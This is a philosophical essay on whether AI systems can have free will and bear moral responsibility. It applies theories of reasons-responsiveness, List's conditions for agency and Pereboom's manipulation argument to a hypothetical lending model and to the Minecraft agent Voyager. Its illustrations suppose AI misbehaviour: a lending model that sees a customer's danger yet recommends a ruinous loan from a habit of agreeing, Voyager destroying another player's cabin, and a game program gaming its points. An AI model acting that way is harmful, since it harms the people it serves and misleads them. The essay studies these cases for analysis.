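David Hunt removes the sign. He imagines that all the neural pathways that could have led Jones to a different decision are blocked, although Jones's deliberation never reaches the blocks. Critics reply that blocking every path except one looks very much like determining the decision, which brings back the incompatibilist's objection.

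A defender of the principle can also say that some small alternative always remains. Jones could at least have shown the other sign, and Joe could have had the moral thought. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers that such alternatives are too slight to matter. If an agent is not responsible because he has no alternatives, Fischer finds it incredible that he could become responsible just because he might have blushed involuntarily and prompted a neurosurgeon to intervene. He compares the idea to alchemy. He admits that he has no decisive argument, but his view seems even more plausible for the model. It would be odd if the model deserved blame only because some numbers inside it might have come out differently and set off the filter.

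Some compatibilists defend the principle by reading "could" more loosely. A man stranded in the wilderness without a car can still drive, in the sense that he has the skill. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to decide otherwise while Black is idle, and so does the model. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, also written by a compatibilist, argues that Frankfurt's stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives. Frankfurt's allies reply that the traditional debate was not about general abilities. If having such an ability were enough, determinism would hardly have seemed a threat, since people keep their skills in a deterministic world.

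### Responsibility without the freedom to do otherwise

Even if Frankfurt is right, his examples do not show that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. Fischer made this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black never interferes with Jones, whereas if determinism is true, prior causes determine every decision Jones makes. Anyone who thinks Jones can be responsible in a deterministic world still has to explain what makes him responsible.

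Fischer and Mark Ravizza's explanation is semicompatibilism, the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not determinism leaves people able to do otherwise. The view depends on a distinction between two kinds of control. An agent has regulative control if she really could have chosen and done something else. She has guidance control if her action comes from her own process of responding to reasons. In their example, Sally steers a dual-control car to the right during a driving lesson. Her instructor lets her, but he would have turned the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she could not have made it go another way.

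According to Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility requires only guidance control. If so, an agent can be responsible without free will in the choice sense, which includes having alternatives, but guidance control would itself be free will in the responsibility sense. List looks for the alternatives required for the choice sense at the level of the agent's aims, where they may be harder to remove.

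Fischer and Ravizza apply their test to the process that produced the action, which they call the mechanism, rather than to the whole agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent with someone like Black standing by will not respond to any reason for doing otherwise, because the intervener would override the response. Fischer and Ravizza therefore set the intervener aside and ask what the mechanism that actually led to the decision would have done if the reasons had been different. This is a thought experiment in Jones's case, but engineers could run the test on the lending model by switching off the filter.

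They would still have to decide what counts as the same process. Suppose the model recommends the loan under its usual instructions but warns Omar when the lender adds "be frank". The same process may have responded to a new reason, or the added instruction may have produced a different process. Fischer acknowledges that such puzzles arise even for people. Ginet suggested testing the agent as he actually was, instead of a mechanism inside him, but Fischer suspects the same difficulty would arise there too.

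### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of reasons-responsiveness. A process is strongly reasons-responsive if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it and act on it. This standard is too demanding, since it would excuse everyone who knows better but gives in to temptation. A process is weakly reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise such a reason and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza used the weak grade as a first approximation, as they recall in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. This standard is too easy to meet, since a lending model that detected a loan's risk only when the customer's surname began with Q would pass.

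Their settled view is that responsibility requires moderate reasons-responsiveness, which sets a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Under the definition quoted in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012), the agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to someone who knows her values and beliefs. But there need only be some possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Coates and Swenson illustrate the pattern with Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he saw no such reason in a price of $1,001 or $5,000, he would not have understood what was wrong with $1,000.

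Suppose that engineers switch off the filter and give the lending model ten versions of Omar's question, each containing a different moral reason sufficient for advising him against the loan. In one he has lost his job, and in another the repayments would use up the money for his daughter's medicine. Suppose too that the engineers can tell when the model has recognised a reason, which is difficult to establish from outside. The model recognises the reason in nine of the ten versions. In three of those nine it advises Omar not to borrow, and in the other six it recommends the loan anyway.

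The model is not strongly reasons-responsive, because it missed one reason and ignored six that it had recognised. It is weakly responsive, because this requires only one success and it had three. It is also moderately responsive, as long as the nine recognised reasons form a sensible pattern. If it missed the tenth only because Omar used an unfamiliar slang word, the pattern is still sensible. If it recognised a debt of £5,000 as a danger but not one of £6,000, that would be a reason to doubt the pattern.

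The model would still have been moderately responsive if it had advised against the loan only once. It might even have qualified after recommending the loan in all ten versions, because the definition requires only that some possible situation would have led it to advise against the loan, and the engineers might not have tried that one. Many readers find this too lenient. If an adviser saw the danger nine times and spoke up three times, most of us would not say he had the control that blame requires, at least until we knew why he kept quiet.

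Alfred Mele raised this objection with the example of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left the house if it had been on fire, so there is at least one sufficient reason he would act on, and the theory makes him responsible for staying at home. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this result but deny that it makes Fred blameworthy. They say that being responsible makes him a candidate for praise or blame without settling whether he should get either, and that he differs from someone whose urges are truly irresistible. The distinction is fair, but their defense depends mostly on a theory of blameworthiness that they had not yet developed.

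They also defend the low standard by claiming that the ability to act on reasons is "all of a piece", so that if Fred's process can react to the fire, it can react to any sufficient reason, including the wedding. This is debatable for people and harder to believe of an opaque learned system, because training can produce very narrow habits. The lending model's three warnings might all come from a learned association with the word "eviction", and would then be no evidence of whether it could have acted on the other reasons. If so, the moderate standard is even more lenient for machines than for people.

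McKenna suggested requiring the agent to act on reasons in more than one situation, though still not as regularly as she recognises them. By 2006 Fischer was willing to consider a stricter condition that would exclude Fred. Coates and Swenson leave the minimum open and propose that responsibility comes in degrees. For example, a depressed woman breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport, and a man breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film. Either would have gone out to collect a million dollars, but presumably a much smaller incentive would have moved the man, so he is more responsible. On this proposal, it matters how different Omar's situation had to be before the model warned him. Three warnings prompted by small changes would count for more than three given only when he was about to lose his home.

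### Kokko's account of responsiveness in AI

Ville Kokko, a philosopher at the University of Turku, applies reasons-responsiveness to AI systems in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kokko sets aside Fischer and Ravizza's three grades of responsiveness, partly because their definitions are all-or-nothing, and argues that an agent can be more or less responsive depending on how far it acts on the right reasons.

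Kokko starts from List's view that an agent's options must be open when we describe the agent in terms of its beliefs and aims. If the choice between them is also undetermined at that level, the agent might see that one option is better and still take the worse one for no reason. Kokko therefore keeps the options open but makes the choice deterministic, so an agent with a single best option takes it. The right reasons are those that take account of all the agent's interests together. An addiction limits freedom because it overrides the agent's other interests, whereas a firm conviction may result from weighing them all.

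Kokko explains many failures of AI systems as failures to weigh goals in this way. A game-playing program that earns points by repeating the same movement on the spot, without trying to finish the game, has only one goal and so nothing to weigh. Kokko contrasts it with an agent that has to reach a flag in a field and may need to go round a wall or open a locked door. If somebody is lying injured on the grass, the agent should usually abandon the flag and help. Systems that cannot weigh goals like this often seem to Kokko less like unfree humans than like things that are not agents at all.

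The lending model is a harder case because it recognises nine of the ten dangers. It falls well short of acting on the right reasons, but Kokko would also need to know why it ignored six of the dangers. It might have weighed them against its other aims, or a trained habit of agreeing with customers might have overridden everything else.

Kokko asks only whether it would make practical sense to treat an AI system as responsible, not whether it really would be responsible. Treating it this way would make sense only if the system could treat the prospect of being held responsible as a reason. The lending model would meet this condition if it gave better advice after being told that an auditor would question it about that advice. That might justify holding the model responsible in the forward-looking sense, but it would not show that the model deserved blame. Kokko describes the whole application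 as very preliminary.

### Whether a trained network can own its process

Guidance control also requires that the process be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, usually in the course of a moral upbringing. Fischer lists three conditions. The agent must see that its choices have effects in the world. It must accept that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude for how it acts. It must also base this view of itself appropriately on evidence. Fischer is writing about humans, and mentions robots only in passing, as something people would rather not be.

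Some AI systems may come close to the first condition. An agent that edits a file, checks the result and corrects its mistake has to keep track of what its actions have changed. Fischer does not specify how much self-awareness the condition requires, so it is unclear whether this amounts to the agent seeing itself as the source of those changes.

It is harder to assess whether a system accepts that it is a fair target of resentment, since an apology like Claude's does not establish this. Present language models have most difficulty with the requirement that this view of themselves be based on evidence. A child learns that she is a fair target of resentment by hurting people and seeing how they react. A language model's statements about itself come largely from human writing and from its developers' decisions about how it should describe itself. If the developers had trained it to deny all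 responsibility, it would probably do so regardless of the results of its actions. A system that formed its view of itself from a record of its own actions and people's responses would come closer to meeting the requirement, and the theory does not rule out such a system.

The theory may become easier for machines to satisfy. Mele describes a philosopher, Phil, who has decided that nobody, himself included, is ever a fair target of resentment. Phil therefore fails the second condition, yet he seems as responsible as anyone. Because of this case, Fischer is willing to consider dropping the condition. An agent would then own its process if it saw, on good evidence, that its choices made a difference. Since the theory also requires an agent to act on just one sufficient reason, a fairly simple system might have guidance control if it recognised some moral reasons and learned from the results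 of its own actions. A critic could take that as evidence that the conditions are too weak, even for people.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, the whole attempt fails for current systems because there is no agent to own the process. Their description fits a hand-written program better than a language model, which may recommend ruinous loans although nobody programmed it to. But a tendency does not become the model's own just because its developers didn't intend it, and Pereboom and Mele doubt that even a responsive process is enough if someone else implanted it.

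## A Minecraft agent said to have free will

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore deny that current AI systems are genuine agents. In the same year, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued that some of these systems already have free will. His abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, uses two examples: Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone that Martela invented. He argues that the only workable way to explain their behavior is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

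Martela calls this functional free will. An entity has it if observers can understand and predict its behaviour only by assuming that it chooses freely. He contrasts it with physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that Voyager has physical free will or consciousness.

Martela takes his three conditions for free will from List, who calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own. List would drop the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser form of free will than a physical one, which he thinks does not exist. He is also more cautious about existing systems, and aims to establish what free will in a machine would require without trying to settle whether any current system has it.

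### How Voyager plays

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes a Minecraft agent built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. Minecraft has no set final goal. Players explore a landscape of blocks, dig up materials and make tools, which let them dig up harder materials. Software describes the character's surroundings to GPT-4 in text rather than images, and GPT-4 writes short programs that control the character.

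Voyager begins by choosing a task. A prompt gives GPT-4 the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It also lists what the character is carrying, what is nearby, how healthy and hungry the character is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then proposes a new task that should not be too hard.

A second prompt asks GPT-4 for a program that will carry out the task. If the program fails, the game returns an error message and GPT-4 rewrites the code. One such message is that making a stick requires two more planks. In another case, the code called for an acacia axe, which Minecraft doesn't have, and GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe after the error message. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task has succeeded. If it has, Voyager adds the program to a library of skills it can reuse. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asks for a different task.

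GPT-4's parameters don't change, so everything Voyager learns is stored in the library and the record of past tasks. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tried. In one run out of three, it got as far as making a diamond tool.

### Goals, options and control

List does not discuss Voyager, but Wang and colleagues report enough about it to go through his conditions.

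**Intentional agency.** An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. Voyager has a description of the character's situation, which fits the definition of a belief, and a task that determines what it does next, such as making a stone shovel, which fits the definition of a desire. Whether having such a task amounts to wanting something in a richer sense matters more when a machine hurts someone.

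List attributes free will to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as he attributes it to a person rather than her brain. Here, it would belong to the combination of GPT-4, the prompts, the skill library and the game software, not to GPT-4 alone.

Sven Nyholm has objected that AI systems do not act on their own because people start and supervise them. List answers that a system may be a choosing agent only while it is active, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for part of the year. Nyholm's objection is weaker against Voyager than against a chatbot, because Voyager, once started, sets itself one task after another.

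Wang and colleagues wrote Voyager's overarching goal, and no step in its process evaluates whether discovering things is worthwhile. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that the free will needed for responsibility includes being able to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, so List's conditions describe only functional autonomy. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold*, Martela thinks that AI systems have less freedom than people over their overarching purposes but that the difference is one of degree. That seems to overstate Voyager's freedom, since it has none over its overarching goal. Still, Voyager meets List's first condition, which requires only that a system act on goals.

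**Alternative possibilities.** Suppose Voyager is in a desert and collects sand. A natural answer to why it didn't look for iron instead is that it wanted to find something new, and that it lacked the tools for iron but could easily get sand. List points out that explanations of this kind assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them in light of its goals, and chooses one on that basis.

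The inference is weaker than it looks, because Frankfurt's Jones also weighs two options and chooses one for a reason, even though Black has secretly made the other impossible. Explaining Jones's decision requires only that both options seemed open to him. List therefore needs his account of what "could" means for an agent, discussed below, to show that Voyager really could have gone for iron.

**Causal control.** List requires that an agent's mental states be the difference-making causes of its actions. A state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not perform the action without the state, and would still perform it with the state in other similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, his intention meets both conditions. His exact pattern of neural firing does not, because his arm would still have gone up if the pattern had been slightly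 different.

These tests are easier to run on Voyager than on a person, because its current intention is a line of text that anyone can read and replace. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave Voyager one of four unfamiliar goals, including a compass and a golden sword. Voyager's actions changed to suit the goal, and it reached each goal in all three attempts. It also made mistakes, such as using cobblestone for fuel, which the game does not allow. But people also make mistakes when carrying out their intentions, and on the whole Voyager meets this condition well.

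Voyager meets the condition only in an ordinary sense of making a difference. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, distinguish this from ultimate difference-making. An ultimate difference-maker is a factor whose value is not determined by anything else in the universe. If determinism is true, no human decision is an ultimate difference-maker, although human decisions still make a difference in the ordinary sense. Björnsson and Pereboom say a marionette's strings can perhaps control the marionette in the same ordinary sense, even though someone is pulling them. An incompatibilist who thinks responsibility requires ultimate difference-making can therefore accept everything Wang and colleagues found without gaining any reason to call Voyager free.

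### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

If a computer's present state fixes its next one, it is hard to see how Voyager could have done anything except collect sand. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

Suppose we describe Voyager by its goals and beliefs: it is in a desert with a wooden pickaxe, it is looking for something new, and it has collected neither sand nor cactus. Many detailed states of the computer fit this description. In one, the software happens to list sand before cactus in the prompt, and the calculation leads to sand. In another, it lists cactus first, and the calculation leads to cactus. Each detailed state has only one possible outcome, but the description of Voyager's goals and beliefs is compatible with both. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics (2015)* develops this idea formally and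 explains how an agent can be able to do otherwise even though the underlying physical system is deterministic.

List concludes that the openness relevant to free will is at the level of agency. But any coarse description leaves things open. If we describe a roulette wheel only by its size and rough speed, the ball could land on red or black, yet nobody thinks the wheel is free. He therefore also requires that viewing the system as a choosing agent explain it clearly better than the alternatives do. In his view, a thermostat fails this test, and so does a chess computer, because one can describe the computer equally well as a rule that maps each board position to the next.

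Voyager is a better candidate than either. Nobody could work out its next task by reading GPT-4's parameters. A critic could accurately give an intermediate explanation, that GPT-4 was completing a prompt that asked for an easy and novel task, but this wouldn't show that Voyager isn't an agent. To complete the prompt usefully, the model has to take account of what the character has, what is nearby and what the goal requires. On List's thin definitions, that is most of what it means to have beliefs and goals.

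A harder problem is what settles the choice. If the order of words in a list tips Voyager towards sand, its goals and beliefs don't settle the choice. But if they do, the agent-level description allows only one outcome, and Voyager no longer seems to have an alternative.

List's discussion of Martin Luther suggests how he would reply. When the authorities told Luther to renounce his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett took this as a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. An option therefore counts as open even if the agent's values rule out taking it. But the agent's values are surely part of its state at that level, so "possible given the agent's state" must mean something like "possible given the agent's state, leaving aside which option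 it prefers". Kokko's version, described earlier, makes this explicit by keeping the options open while letting the agent's reasons determine which one it takes.

It also explains why List rejects unpredictability as a test of free will. An agent with stable preferences and good reasons will often be easy to predict, as List is when he orders a drink. Voyager tends to move from wood to stone to iron, as anyone who knows the game could guess. If it sometimes tried to mine iron with its bare hands, it would be harder to predict, but there would be no more reason to call it free.

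### Choosing without moral thought

Imagine Voyager joins a server where other people play. It needs planks, so it takes apart a cabin that a player named Priya spent a month building. On List's account, it may have done this of its own free will, because it could have cut down a tree instead and its goal made the difference to what it did.

List would still not hold Voyager responsible unless it was also capable of moral thought. Voyager's description of its surroundings would include the cabin only as blocks of wood. A two-year-old who pulls apart her brother's model ship is in roughly the same position, since she chooses to do it but doesn't know that it wrongs him.

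The comparison is not quite exact, because GPT-4 can write a sensible paragraph about respecting other players' property, though Voyager never prompts it to. Wang and colleagues could add a line telling Voyager to leave other people's buildings alone, and it would probably avoid cabins much as it avoids lava. List does not specify how much moral cognition responsibility requires, but presumably the agent must have some grasp of why the cabin matters to Priya. Avoiding cabins because of one added line would not show that Voyager has this grasp.

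Martela agrees that free will is not enough for responsibility, though Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as calling it one step closer to responsibility. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and train it not to attack, but its owner remains responsible. He says we can likewise blame the drone, while the developer carries the main responsibility.

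Blaming a dog in this way mostly involves forward-looking responsibility. Its owner scolds it so that it will behave better, and few people think the dog deserves to suffer for what it did. Voyager could be responsible in that sense with very little freedom, as long as people's response changes its later behaviour. But the most effective response would be to delete the cabin-stripping program from its skill library and edit its prompt. That is hard to distinguish from repairing a tool, and its justification doesn't depend on List's three conditions.

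### Why chance adds no control

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and it is tempting to look for freedom there. At each step the model calculates a score for every possible next word, or part of a word. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, exp means raising e (about 2.718) to a power, the denominator sums over all the words, and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

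Suppose GPT-4 is writing Voyager's next task and has written "collect" so far. It gives "sand" a score of 2, "cactus" 1 and "iron" 0, and we can ignore all other words. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponentials are taken, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "sand" approaches 1.

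The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 produces "sand", one between 0.67 and 0.91 produces "cactus", and anything higher produces "iron". The number usually comes from a deterministic routine whose output only looks random. *Stochastic CHAOS (2026)* distinguishes this deliberate randomness from variation in how the hardware and software run, which persists even at temperature zero. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains? (2025)* found that models sometimes behave almost deterministically even at higher temperatures.

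Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for everything except the choice of tasks, where they used 0.1 to encourage variety. With the scores above, a temperature of 0.1 would produce "cactus" about once in 22,000 draws. Chance matters at this setting only when two words have nearly equal scores. If "sand" scored 2 and "cactus" 1.9, "cactus" would come up about 27% of the time.

Pereboom's objection to chance in human decisions also concerns near ties. He and Björnsson describe a decision in which moral reasons favour one action, prudential reasons favour another, and the two sets are about equally strong. On the libertarian theory they criticise, everything about the agent up to that point leaves open which decision she will make. She has no further role, so nothing about her settles the outcome. Pereboom concludes that she lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

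Björnsson and Pereboom write about people, but their reasoning extends to Voyager. When "sand" and "cactus" are nearly tied, the choice depends on the random number, which has nothing to do with Voyager's goals or with what is in the desert. Replacing the deterministic routine that generates the number with an undetermined physical process would not give Voyager any more control over the choice.

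List's third condition, control, requires that the agent's beliefs and goals make the difference to the outcome. No change in Voyager's goals would have changed the number, so Voyager did not control it. This holds even if the routine is part of Voyager, as one could argue because List attributes free will to the system as a whole.

Chance need not take control away, either. The scores make it almost certain that Voyager will collect sand or cactus, both sensible choices, and the draw only determines which. A woman who tosses a coin to choose between two good restaurants still controls whether she eats well. However, she also decided to toss the coin, whereas Wang and colleagues chose Voyager's temperature.

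When Voyager's developers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random sequence, the number of items Voyager discovered fell by 93%, because some tasks are too hard if an agent attempts them out of order. The experiment measured competence, not freedom, but it suggests that Voyager succeeded by fitting its tasks to its circumstances, which is also the part of the process that looks most like choosing.

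Language models are not good at generating randomness themselves. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models asked to choose at random fail to match their own probability estimates, although powerful ones can if given a random seed. A model therefore seems to have little control over chance even when asked to produce it.

The case for free will in machines doesn't depend on random sampling. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave moral dilemmas to a language model with its temperature set to zero, which removes that randomness, then introduced new facts such as personal relationships or social pressure. The model adjusted its judgments, which Porter takes as evidence that it responds to reasons and so has free will in a compatibilist sense. The evidence is modest, since a system that merely predicted how people discuss dilemmas would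 also change its answer when the dilemma changed. It is still the right kind of evidence, because it concerns what the model's answers depend on.

### Keshet's argument from commitment

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, agrees that chance is not choice and goes much further. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
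2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency constitutes the free will that is relevant to responsibility.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither of these capacities, and so lack that free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting deliberate deception, which expresses a commitment to a course of action, with harm caused during an epileptic seizure, which doesn't. Careless acts fit the premise less well. When Nora clicked past the warning and lost the professor's notes, she was not committed to destroying them. But Keshet also speaks of actions that express evaluative stances, and Nora's click expressed one, since she put her train first. The premise is plausible if "commitment" is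 broad enough to include such stances.

In the second premise, "intentionality" means being about something. A woman who thinks she sees a dog in a yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C on a colder day is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. The woman's thought has intrinsic intentionality, while the thermometer's reading has only the derived kind. Keshet argues that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has taken on and can recognise if she breaks it.

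The third premise takes free will to consist in acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own and controlling them, and it does not require indeterminism. This is free will in the responsibility sense, because Keshet is looking for the agency that responsibility needs. List is concerned with the choice sense, and Voyager could have free will in one sense but not the other. Keshet and List would still disagree about Voyager, because List's first condition requires beliefs and goals, and Keshet thinks a language model's apparent beliefs belong to it no more than the temperature reading belongs to the thermometer.

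The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Keshet says that training teaches a model to predict the next word from statistical regularities, and that the model picks words by sampling, without deliberating or endorsing anything. In his view, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, only do more of the same. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but developers now commonly then train models on scored answers that the models have sampled. Next-word prediction on human text is therefore only part of what shapes them, although a high score does not mean the model is committed to the answer.

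List's distinction between levels provides a better reply. A complete account of how a model calculates its next word does not show that it has no beliefs, just as a complete account of Keshet's neurons would not show that he has none. The purpose of training also does not determine what training produces. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who note that activities such as investing, or getting from Prague to Toronto, push people to form accurate beliefs. Predicting text might do the same to a model. They say only that this is a real possibility, and that whether it has happened is largely an empirical question.

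List's empirical evidence is Gurnee and Tegmark's work on units that track places and dates. They found that a model's representations of space and time held up when the prompt was reworded, and covered both cities and landmarks. This is more structure than one might expect from a store of phrases. But a state can reliably track something without being a belief, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature. To count as a belief, the state should also guide what the system does and change when it turns out to be wrong.

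Voyager's switch from an acacia axe to a wooden one comes closer, since thermometers don't correct themselves this way. Keshet could reply that the error message was just more text and appeal to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which holds that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. Voyager's words have some connection to things outside language, because a program for digging iron either adds iron to the inventory or doesn't. But the connection is weak, since the results reach GPT-4 as text and the world they describe is software.

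Keshet does not say what would show that a state means something to the system that has it. He takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists in, and allows that it may be physical. If it is physical, a machine might have it, and he needs more than a description of the mechanism to rule that out.

In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections. One comes from followers of Dennett, who say that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system does not show what the system is. This is a fair reply to Dennett but a less fair one to List, who treats explanatory success only as evidence of agency, much as success in explaining falling objects is evidence of gravity.

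Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that a model could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Most functionalists would agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, because they also care about the causal roles of the states in between. Keshet says little about those states except to repeat that they lack intrinsic meaning.

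He replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a model does. This assumes that a process cannot be both statistical and responsive to reasons. The imagined tests on the lending model suggest that it can be both. Whether the model responds to Omar's reasons depends on how its advice changes when those reasons change, and its method of calculation does not settle that.

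The last objection is that models already produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Denying any such capacity is too strong, since Porter reports that a model revised its decisions when prompts pointed out inconsistencies. Perhaps the model was only going along with the person asking, but Keshet's general argument about sampling cannot explain why it revised them.

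His claim about regarding one's actions as one's own is better supported. Wang and colleagues wrote the phrase "my ultimate goal" in Voyager's prompt, and software pastes in the list of completed and failed tasks, so neither shows that Voyager regards its actions as its own. What language models say about themselves is also weak evidence. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models? (2025)*, Google's Gemini usually denied having a sampling temperature, although it had one.

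If Priya asked Voyager why it took her cabin apart, GPT-4 could answer from the record of tasks that Voyager needed planks, and this might well be true. She could fairly object that needing planks was no reason to destroy a month's work. Voyager has no step for reassessing what it did in light of her objection, and it would take apart the next cabin too unless somebody changed the prompt.

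## An agent whose values were put there by others

Voyager could not reconsider the goal that its developers gave it. Many people would therefore blame the developers, and not Voyager, for what happened to Priya's cabin. They would say that whoever gave an agent its values is responsible for what it does, and the agent is not. Pereboom starts from a similar thought about a human being and argues that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame for anything.

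Pereboom's argument does not depend on whether people could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black never interferes with Jones, but in Pereboom's examples something beyond the agent's control produces the decision. McKenna says in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that among philosophers who agree with Frankfurt that responsibility does not require alternatives, the dispute over determinism depends largely on examples like Pereboom's.

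### Professor Plum's four histories

In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for his own advantage, and kills her. The cases differ only in what causes his decision. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* gives the cases as they appear in Pereboom's 2014 book.

In the first case, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing he will then decide to kill her. He would not have killed her otherwise. In the second, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day kill White. In the third, the community Plum grew up in trained him to be just as selfish, completing the training before he was able to resist it, and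 nobody has touched his brain. In the last, Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature led to the same selfish reasoning and the same murder.

In all of these cases, Plum meets the conditions for free action that leading compatibilists have proposed. The murder is in character, and his desire to commit it is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire. He would have refrained if he had expected worse consequences for himself, and he usually does what is right when he has little to gain from doing wrong.

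Pereboom's argument is:

1. Plum does not deserve blame for killing White when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. No difference between the button and the early programming matters to whether he deserves blame. Nor does any difference between the programming and the strict upbringing, or between the strict upbringing and ordinary determinism.
3. Therefore, Plum does not deserve blame in the ordinary deterministic world.

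If the argument works, the compatibilists' conditions are not enough for basic desert, because Plum meets them all. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of Plum's innocence is that factors beyond his control determined his decision. If determinism is true, factors beyond our control determine everyone's decisions.

Pereboom defends the second premise one step at a time. The neuroscientists program Plum decades before the murder in one case and press the button moments before it in another, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to excuse Plum in only one of them. The strict upbringing is a more ordinary way of producing the same selfishness. In the ordinary world nobody set out to make Plum a murderer, which looks like a more important difference. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. Plum still seems blameless, so the neuroscientists'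 intentions can't have been what excused him.

This reply is more convincing for the button than for the programming. If a brain tumour suddenly made a kind man ruthless, most people would excuse him, even though nobody planned it. But a chance event that shapes someone's brain before birth is hard to distinguish from ordinary genetics, and few people think that bad genes excuse a murderer who meets all the compatibilists' conditions. So someone who finds Plum innocent after the early programming may be responding to the fact that other people programmed him.

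### McKenna runs the series backwards

McKenna accepts for the sake of argument that the four cases are alike and challenges the first premise. He calls this a hard-line reply. A soft-line reply looks for a difference between the cases, but McKenna advises against it because an incompatibilist can usually amend the story until Plum meets whatever condition he was missing. To prevent this, a compatibilist would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of an ordinary free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do so.

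McKenna begins with an ordinary Plum, who had a normal childhood, can feel remorse or pride, and resents people who wrong him. Someone undecided about determinism should say it is unclear whether this Plum is blameless. But if no difference between the cases matters, it is also unclear whether Plum is blameless after a strict upbringing, after early programming, and even when the neuroscientists press the button. McKenna claims only that Pereboom isn't entitled to assume that Plum isn't responsible in that last case. He does not claim to have shown that Plum is responsible.

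Pereboom's second premise implies only that Plum is responsible in all four cases or in none. The dispute is therefore about which case we can judge most reliably. Pereboom argues that an undecided person should still be open to clarifying examples, and that the button case is one. McKenna concedes that this case should incline such a person somewhat more toward incompatibilism, but he denies that it should settle the question.

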